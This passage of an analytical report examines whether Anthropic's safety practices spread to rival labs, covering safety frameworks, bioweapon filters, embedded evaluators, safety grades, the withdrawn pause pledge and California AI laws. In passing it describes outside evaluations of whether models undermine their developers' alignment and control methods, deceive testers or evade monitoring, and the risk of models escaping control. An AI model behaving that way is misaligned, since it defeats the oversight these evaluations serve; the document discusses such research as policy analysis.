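Some of the thresholds are very similar. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and similar weapons concerns a model that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's refers to a novice with a basic technical background, and one of Microsoft's refers to a person with a STEM education. Cohere's framework, by contrast, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, so Cohere could follow it fully without testing whether a model can help build a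 weapon. The count of twelve therefore overstates how far Anthropic's version has spread.

Few of the frameworks deal directly with alignment. Google DeepMind's lists misalignment as a danger, Naver's and xAI's list loss of control, and Magic's lists models that copy themselves and keep running on their own. Meta's and G42's cover only weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's own framework at the time dealt with misalignment indirectly, through its threshold for automating AI research. Most companies therefore had little to copy from Anthropic on misalignment, the danger that outsiders find hardest to check, and the clearest provision came from a rival.

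Anthropic also deserves less credit for the idea than the order of publication suggests. METR says it introduced the idea in 2023, and that a company first tried it that September. METR's researchers had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release, so OpenAI could have heard the idea from them directly.

International summits explain many of the later publication dates. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks or drafts in the month of the Paris summit. If each company had acted because it was losing recruits to Anthropic, the dates would probably have been more scattered. Despite the promise, at least eight of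 the twenty signatories had not published a framework by December 2025, including the French lab Mistral and the Chinese lab Z.ai.

Governments might not have asked for these promises in Seoul if Anthropic and OpenAI had not already shown that a company could publish a framework and stay in business. In that case, Anthropic would still have influenced Meta, but mainly through diplomacy rather than the market-like forces the theory describes.

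OpenAI is the best case for direct influence, because it published its framework within three months of Anthropic's, before the Seoul promises and before any law required one. But Britain had asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. *Two Anthropics* (2026), a commentator's essay on Anthropic, argues that OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have developed their frameworks in parallel under similar regulatory pressure, and that this makes the race-to-the-top theory harder to falsify than it looks. Laws in California and New York came too late to explain the early frameworks, but they and the EU's rules are a better explanation for later revisions, which the Future of Life Institute found were fuller as compliance deadlines approached.

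### Filters against biological weapons

Under the RSP, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025. Anthropic says that the policy pushed it to build more accurate classifiers, that the cost was reasonable, and that some other companies, which it doesn't name, have since installed similar ones.

OpenAI deployed such a system slightly before Anthropic. When it released its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, it added a monitor that screened conversations for biological and chemical threats. Anthropic had published research on its own classifiers a few months earlier, so OpenAI may still have learned from that work.

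But OpenAI also had its own evidence. Its tests had found that models such as deep research, before it added safeguards, were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Two labs whose models become dangerous in the same year are likely to install the same kind of protection that year, even if neither has read the other's papers. It would be stronger evidence of copying if a lab installed filters well before its own tests showed a need for them, or made them stricter than its tests justified in order to match Anthropic's.

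These filters satisfy the fourth premise better than most frameworks do, because they work regardless of why the lab installed them. But they can't spread to every developer, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

### System cards and other cases where Anthropic followed

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic published its first comparable document, for Claude 2, that July. Anthropic has since made its cards unusually long. Publishing a card is now common, but companies don't do it reliably. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a frontier model, and xAI published its card for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model.

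OpenAI also adopted outside testing early. It says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and by 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought it worked with a wider range of outside testers than its rivals did.

OpenAI was the first of the large labs to publish its full whistleblowing policy, after press reports about the restrictive agreements it had asked departing staff to sign. By June 2026 Anthropic had published one too, but none of the other seven companies in the institute's index had. This was a race to the top of a sort, though it began with OpenAI's embarrassment over the press reports.

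The most recent case began on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI released data on how well its successive models predict text, a rough measure of how fast AI is improving. Anthropic published its own figures less than two weeks later, on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while arguing that the measure is easy to game.

This evidence limits the credit due to Anthropic, because system cards and outside tests would probably have existed without the company. It doesn't contradict Amodei, who has said he doesn't mind which lab leads.

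### Risk Reports

Fewer rivals have followed Anthropic in publishing Risk Reports. Anthropic published its first in February 2026, after the pilot that METR reviewed, and promised a new one every three to six months. Unlike a system card, each report covers everything the company is running.

No rival seems to have an exact equivalent. The nearest is the METR pilot report of early 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. That report also assessed companies rather than single products, and METR designed the exercise to be repeatable. But METR wrote the report, so none of the four companies had to set out its own case for the public to attack.

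It may be too early for rivals to have copied Risk Reports, since Meta needed 17 months to publish a framework. Risk Reports are also less attractive to copy than frameworks, because a framework describes what a company intends to do, while a Risk Report can require it to admit mistakes, such as the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. Few customers would ask a lab why it hasn't published a Risk Report.

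### Embedded evaluators

Rivals have responded to embedded evaluation more quickly than to any other practice. Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on 12 September. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's. By the end of the month, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies had committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to their training, testing and deployment.

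Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia then joined a White House accord on AI safety at the end of September, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which reported that officials were considering making the commitments binding. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promised to work with independent "auditors or evaluators", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This promise is looser than Altman's, since an auditor can do a great deal of work without an employee's access.

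Anthropic began giving METR's team that access in October and said it was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Much of what outside evaluators will examine at OpenAI is alignment work that customers cannot inspect. Until recently, academic computer scientists could not inspect it either. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's methods for aligning and controlling them. The team will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened inside the company, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. METR will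 search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed.

However, the terms are weaker than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks of access are "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for further access. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model had deceived its testers, it could tell OpenAI's executives and the board committee on safety, which will receive the full findings, but not the public.

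Anthropic's arrangement also has limits, and the company redacted parts of METR's November report. Both companies' terms at least allow evaluators to disclose that restrictions affected their conclusions. The terms differ mainly in how freely evaluators can investigate, because at OpenAI each organisation works within an agreed scope.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but notes that the company presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The pledge is fairly good evidence for the race to the top, because it came within days and no law required it. What happened next suggests a weakness in the mechanism. Anthropic's example moved OpenAI towards a demanding standard, but the accord then offered an easier one, and OpenAI has so far met the easier one. This may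 change, as Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

OpenAI had other reasons to admit outside evaluators. In July 2026, before Amodei's essay, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They did not ask for embedded evaluators, but their statement showed Altman that some of his own staff wanted stronger oversight. OpenAI had also already let outsiders test its systems. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes three weeks of tests, with deep access, on the monitoring that OpenAI used in July.

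For the fourth premise, the details of these agreements matter more than the number of labs that sign them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways for evaluators to escalate concerns. A six-week visit falls well short of continuous assessment. Apollo Research warned that the exercise "may not amount to much" if evaluators' findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

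### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, grades companies on all of these practices. Its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven experts then graded the domains they knew about. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; David Krueger, an alignment researcher; and Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, the group whose strategy officer argued with Amodei in October. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

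| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | F |
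| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | F |

These grades come from the scorecard. The report's text in places lists OpenAI's overall grade as a C+ and the highest existential safety grade as a C-. On the scorecard, however, OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and no company has higher than a D+ for existential safety.

Anthropic is two grade steps ahead of OpenAI in information sharing, which outsiders can check by looking up what each company has published. The two have the same grade in existential safety, which covers whether a company is prepared to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing this risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to companies presenting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. These grades are close to what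 one would expect if visible work did the most to earn a company a reputation for safety.

The index can't establish this by itself, because it measures visible work best. The institute says companies control what they disclose, it can't verify their claims, and poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. A lab that did excellent alignment research in secret would look much like one that did none. Even in existential safety, the reviewers found that none of the top three companies had an explicit safety strategy. Those three scored above the rest only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers.

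Disclosure also counts directly towards the overall score. If xAI raised its information-sharing grade from a D to Anthropic's B+, its overall score would rise by almost 0.4, from an F to roughly a D. It could do that without changing how it trains Grok. One of the ten indicators in that domain is whether a company filled in the institute's own survey.

The trend offers little support for the third premise. Of the eight companies that the institute also graded in its winter 2025 edition, Meta improved, three kept the same grade, and OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. If Anthropic were steadily raising its rivals' standards, more of their grades should have risen. However, the two editions were only half a year apart, and the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, that could have lowered some grades. The index also appeared before the pledges on embedded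 evaluators.

### How much credit Anthropic deserves

Without internal documents from rival labs, the best way to judge Anthropic's influence is to estimate when those labs would have adopted each practice anyway. OpenAI would probably have published a framework by February 2025, the deadline it agreed to in Seoul. It published one in December 2023, so Anthropic's direct example brought the framework forward by 14 months at most. That example may have had no direct effect on Meta, which published in the month of the deadline. Anthropic deserves more credit if its framework made the Seoul promises possible, which is plausible but hard to prove.

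Practices also spread when people change jobs. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, and Schulman is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. A researcher who knows how to build a good classifier or run an alignment test will probably do it at her next employer, whether or not that employer worries about its reputation. Some practices would therefore spread even if no lab competed on safety. The hiring messages that Amodei describes may well add to this, but the dates of adoption aren't enough to separate the two effects.

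Anthropic has the strongest claim to credit for OpenAI's early framework and the September pledges on embedded evaluators. It can claim part of the credit for bioweapon filters, because OpenAI had its own evidence and acted at about the same time. It can claim little credit for starting system cards or outside testing, though it made the cards longer and more candid.

Rivals have most readily copied practices they could write down, announce within months and carry out without delaying a product. They have been slower to adopt practices that require them to publish bad news or let outsiders inspect their work freely. Those slower practices would reveal the most about alignment, so how easily a practice spreads is a poor guide to its value.

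*Two Anthropics* suggests comparing how fast safety practices spread with how fast capabilities do. At Z.ai, capabilities spread faster. Its GLM-5.3 model came close to Mythos at exploiting software flaws within about eight months, but in June 2026, 33 months after Anthropic published the RSP, Z.ai still had no safety framework.

Influence can also lower standards. One of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by withdrawing its promise to pause unilaterally.

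## Why labs weakened their pledges when rivals did not match them

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and gave its rivals' likely behaviour as the main reason. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), repeats the argument that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

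### The cost of keeping a safeguard alone

This is a collective action problem, in which everyone in a group would gain if they all did something, but a member who does it alone loses. Suppose two labs each have a costly safeguard, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model, and each must decide whether to keep it. Each cell of the table uses invented numbers to show the value of the outcome, first to Lab A and then to Lab B.

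| | Lab B keeps the safeguard | Lab B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps the safeguard | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Lab A drops it | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both labs do best if both keep the safeguard. A lab that keeps it alone gets 0, because it pays for the safeguard, falls behind and still faces the danger from its rival's model. Each lab's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If Lab A thinks Lab B will keep the safeguard with probability *p*, keeping it is worth 3*p* to Lab A on average, and dropping it is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Keeping it is better only if *p* is above 50%. Two labs that both want the safeguard may still drop it because neither trusts the other to keep it.

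The problem is worse if Lab B cares mostly about winning, so that being the only lab to drop the safeguard is worth 4 to it instead of 2. Lab B then drops it whatever Lab A does. Lab A can foresee this and drops it too, so each gets 1. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, thinks some labs are like this. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

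In theory, a promise to match could solve the problem even then. If Lab A says it will keep the safeguard only as long as Lab B does, Lab B can no longer get the 4 and has to choose between 3 and 1, so it keeps the safeguard. But this works only if Lab A can see what Lab B has done and respond before Lab B gains a useful lead. A rival can test a filter in an afternoon, but it can't easily find out how thoroughly another lab has checked its model's aims.

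### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It defined the third level, ASL-3, in detail and began applying it in May 2025, mainly to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. It left the fourth and fifth levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

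Anthropic's pledge always had an exception, which *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces through the policy's versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was close, and Anthropic would have acted only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 the company widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was firm.

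### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but changed what it will do about more dangerous models, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. The company no longer promises to stop if it can't keep the risk acceptable. Some of its own requirements, including security that could protect a model from theft by a hostile state, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

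The policy now lists Anthropic's plans beside those recommendations, and the plans can fall well short of them. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even its own chief executive could not use them to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic's own plan for that stage is to keep central logs of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, complete some ambitious security projects and publish Risk Reports, but it could do all of this and still be unable to make that argument.

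The change that matters most for hidden alignment work was to Anthropic's threshold for models that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed this threshold. Two weeks after deciding that it had not, the company replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. It also dropped its commitment to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals if a model crossed the old threshold.

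The timing looks bad, though Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year. The new Risk Reports also cover misalignment whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, so Anthropic publishes more about alignment than it used to. But it has promised less about what it will do if the reports find problems.

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. By April the company had met two of them by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on how new data retention rules could improve its safeguards. In June it introduced the 30-day storage rule that business customers resisted. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met another goal in October, three months early, by building an automated system to find jailbreaks in its filters against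 biological weapons.

Anthropic also made new promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their safeguards overall, delaying if necessary |
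| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weaker safeguards | Nothing specific |

The third promise puts the race to the top in writing and commits Anthropic to following as well as leading. The last row describes a gap that Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and he thinks it is the most likely situation. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report if marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from everyone else's, plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

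### Anthropic's assessment of its own theory

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said the race to the top was one part of its original plan that had worked, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had soon adopted similar frameworks. It also thought the policy had made its own staff treat safeguards as a requirement for releasing a model. The plan had worked less well outside the industry. Anthropic had hoped governments would help with safeguards that no company could provide alone, but its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case to them.

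Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models helped people with biology, but the results were ambiguous too, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic may also have been unable to implement the later safeguards. The research organisation RAND had concluded that its highest security level, designed to protect against the most capable states, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its own upper levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have defeated their purpose.

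This account is fair, but it uses a rather easy test of the race-to-the-top theory. Rivals copied the practice of publishing a framework, but they did not make it safe for Anthropic to keep the most demanding promise in its own framework.

### Karnofsky's case against the old rules

Karnofsky thinks the old rules would have been a problem even without competitors, because they distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to pause, possibly for years. If a new model would add a tenth to revenue of $17 billion a quarter, the pause would cost about $1.7 billion a quarter, and the people interpreting an ambiguous test would know that. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure.

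He also argues that impossible targets don't motivate people. Making Claude resist jailbreaks about biological weapons was difficult but achievable, and the goal got many departments to work together on something they might otherwise have neglected. Security against hostile states was so far off that staff could either gamble on long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline never came. He compares this to running, where someone trying to beat her own record will probably run faster than if she aims for the world record.

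Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause could be worthwhile in some circumstances as a warning to the world, but thinks that in the current political climate it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thinks a lab may become unable to show that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous.

Karnofsky's argument about distorted judgement is convincing, but it doesn't support only version 3.0. A company that can't judge a test fairly because one answer would cost it billions could keep the pledge and let someone else decide. Anthropic says there were no well-established organisations to do such outside review. By November 2026, however, METR had studied Anthropic's models from inside the company and disagreed with it about a threshold. An outside judge would not have stopped Anthropic from falling behind during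 a pause, so the case for dropping the pledge depends more on competition than on Karnofsky's point about incentives.

### The people who had relied on the promise

Some critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new policy. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy constrained the company. Others said that people had made career decisions because of it. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the pledge, but argued that breaking it would make future agreements harder, between labs and with governments.

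Karnofsky replied that the policy had always allowed for revision, and that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitment was binding. If recruits joined because of the pledge, Anthropic benefited from it before having to make the sacrifices it required, and then changed it. This is a problem for Amodei's theory, in which recruits tell other companies which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. They will have less reason to do so if they think the practice may not last.

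Under version 3.0, Anthropic judges for itself whether its safety arguments are strong, and no finding in a Risk Report automatically blocks a release. Mowshowitz also feared that without the pledge, the company would stop maintaining its ability to pause. Contracts, staffing and computing plans could make stopping very difficult by the time anyone wanted to.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more positively. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they preferred. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they saw less of a loss than others did.

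But they also thought Anthropic could have promised more. It could have committed to minimum spending on its Roadmap goals, for example, or required its board to approve every model above a certain level of ability. Neither commitment would have depended on what rivals did. They added that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should push harder for it.

The critics and GovAI can both be largely right. The rewrite may have changed little about what Anthropic would have done in a crisis, since the company already had an exception it could use. It did more to make the company's next promise less credible.

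### Clauses that point to a rival

Other labs besides Anthropic had competitor-relative clauses, which let a lab relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks compared their risks with competitors' in some way.

OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, has the most conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted them. It removed that line in September, but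 still allowed itself weaker security for a model if models at least as capable were public with weaker security.

Meta's definition of danger takes rivals' models into account. A Meta model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. If a rival's model could cause the same catastrophe, Meta's might not count as critical, and the company would not need to announce an exception to its pledge. Microsoft and Amazon also consider how much a model adds to what other tools can already do.

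Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind added one in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. Anthropic claims credit for rivals' frameworks because they appeared after its own in a similar sequence. By that reasoning, the dates are also evidence that it spread the exceptions. However, METR had suggested such exceptions in 2023, so all three labs may have taken the idea from METR.

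### How three small steps add up

Suppose three labs have equally capable models, and 1,000 people a year ask each model for help with a weapon. Every lab's filter stops 99% of them, so 10 people get help from each lab, or 30 in total.

1. Customers complain about Lab A's filter, and the lab loosens it to stop 98%. It now helps 20 people.
2. Lab B points out that an equally capable model already stops only 98%, so going down to 97% would add little. It now helps 30 people.
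3. Lab C points to Lab B and goes down to 96%. It now helps 40 people.

The total has tripled to 90, although each new filter was only one percentage point looser than the loosest one already in use. Lab A can now cite Lab C's filter to justify loosening its own again. OpenAI's conditions would prevent the second and third steps, because a lab that must remain more protective than its rival could not go below 98%. It could still drop from 99% to just above 98%, so the other labs would only have to be slightly more careful than the least careful one.

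The reasoning behind these clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if an attacker can use another model. This is sometimes true, but Williams and colleagues list several exceptions. The attacker may not know which model has weaker safeguards, may find it hard to switch, or may do more harm by combining two models with different strengths. A lab also has to judge a rival's model and safeguards from outside, and it may struggle to judge even its own.

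The argument for relaxing a safeguard when rivals lack it is weakest for alignment. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. One lab's carelessness does not reduce the harm that the other's model could do. Labs can also judge a rival's carelessness least reliably in alignment. A competitor-relative clause that covered misalignment would therefore let a lab relax a safeguard that still mattered because of carelessness it could hardly check.

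The law might discourage some uses of these clauses. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that he would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five liable. A lab that removed a safeguard it had installed would also find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

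### What labs did after February 2026

There is no clear case of a lab formally using one of these clauses. Williams and colleagues named no such case in October 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one lab pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to announce that it was using its clause. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could rely on a comparison with rivals without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement from them is weaker evidence that they have not done so.

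A lab can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did. This let Anthropic drop the pledge without showing that any particular rival had weaker safeguards, as the old exception would have required. Moonshot used similar reasoning without an exception clause when it tried to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro from extending the frontier of hacking ability.

There is little evidence that rivals followed Anthropic's example after February. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Safety Index panel said in the summer that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. But Axios doesn't say when they did so, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added their clauses about a year before version 3.0. Labs also made some stronger promises later in 2026, including on embedded evaluators. Williams and Freund's fear that others would use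 Anthropic's change as an excuse is reasonable, but the evidence so far neither confirms nor rules it out.

Anthropic's revisions since then have mostly been modest improvements. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company can pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had cut something from the public report, but it also reduced the number of employees entitled to see the full text from all those with regular clearance to at least 200.

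On 30 November 2026, nine months after it dropped the pledge, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company would hold back the release while it strengthened safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described it as a delay in training. That would be a bigger step, because a lab can use a finished model internally long before releasing it.

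The delay supports Karnofsky's claim that a lab can drop a promise to pause and still pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the delay may also have hurt the company less than its argument about competition would suggest. But the delay was short, which may have reassured investors. The old policy could have required a pause of years, and a lab that can withstand a six-week delay may not be able to withstand one that long.

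## Safety positioning toward governments and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic said it dropped its pledge to pause mainly because rivals could carry on while it stopped. A law that bound every frontier lab would remove that reason, and Anthropic has taken part in debates over such laws since 2024. Many people distrust a market leader that asks for regulation. Some think Anthropic wants strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and others think it wants weak rules that would prevent stricter ones.

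### How a rule can serve the companies it regulates

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated firms instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that costs each household a dollar a year may be worth millions to one company, so the company lobbies for it and the households don't notice. One benefit Stigler described was control over who may enter a market. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since the board's creation in 1938.

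Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a safety law raises costs by $1 per account for a large lab and $3 per account for its smaller rivals. If the rivals pass on most of the increase and prices rise by $2, the large lab earns $1 more on each account and the rivals earn $1 less. The large lab's total profit rises unless the higher price drives away too many customers.

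Compliance can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If a law's tests, paperwork and lawyers cost every lab $20 million a year (an invented figure), a lab that earns $600 million a year would spend more than 3% of its revenue on compliance. Anthropic would spend about 0.03%, based on its third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year.

Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in 1983 why such rules can win public support. Baptists supported laws closing liquor shops on Sundays because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal liquor while the shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. Yandle's story doesn't imply that the Baptists were insincere or that the laws were bad. Anthropic is harder to classify because one company can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Its researchers may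 want a rule that prevents a catastrophe, and its sales staff may be glad that the same rule slows a rival.

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can ask four things about a rule it supports:

- Who pays to comply? Capture is more likely if the cost falls mainly on rivals, as it does when a law requires something its sponsor already does.
- Who is exempt? An exemption for small companies counts against the charge that a rule exists to keep newcomers out.
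- Who opposed the rule? If it protected all large labs, most of them should have supported it.
- Does the sponsor also back rules that bind itself most? A company that only wanted an advantage would not.

These questions work best for rules that are too strict. A company can also capture regulation by sponsoring a law that does little for safety but displaces a better one. Detecting this requires comparing the sponsored law with the law that would otherwise apply.

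### SB 1047 and SB 53

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. A start-up that built a product on another developer's model would normally have had no duties under the bill.

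Anthropic at first offered to support SB 1047 only if it was amended. It objected to letting the state punish a developer before any harm had occurred, and to creating a new agency for frontier models. Legislators accepted many of its changes. In August 2024 Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Elon Musk supported it, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

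A company that wanted to shut out competitors would probably not have asked for a law that was cheaper to comply with and created no new agency. But a lab that put safety above everything else might have accepted the stronger version. The amendments reduced the state's power over Anthropic and everyone else, which looks most like an ordinary company protecting itself from a regulator it didn't trust. Amodei gives a more public-spirited reason in *Policy on the AI Exponential*: nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have required pointless work and missed the real dangers.

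Anthropic was less hesitant about SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to the bill, and endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires frontier developers to report serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold below 1% of Anthropic's current annual revenue.

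SB 53 probably cost Anthropic very little. Anthropic wrote, when it published the framework the law requires, that much of it "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years". The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. A large lab that had never written a framework would have had more to do. Salop and Scheffman would expect a company to gain from regulation in this way, but a sincere race to the top would also end with a law requiring the stragglers to do what the leaders already did voluntarily. Legislators may prefer such laws whatever the leaders' motives. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of AI laws up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed.

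The cost of complying is therefore weak evidence for the charge of regulatory capture. The $500 million exemption is evidence against it, and the behaviour of the other large labs is stronger evidence.

### What OpenAI and Meta wanted

OpenAI and Meta both opposed SB 1047, though they should have welcomed safety laws if such laws protected all the large labs from newcomers. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that met certain federal or European commitments as already complying with state rules. Meta went further and set up its own political group in California to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

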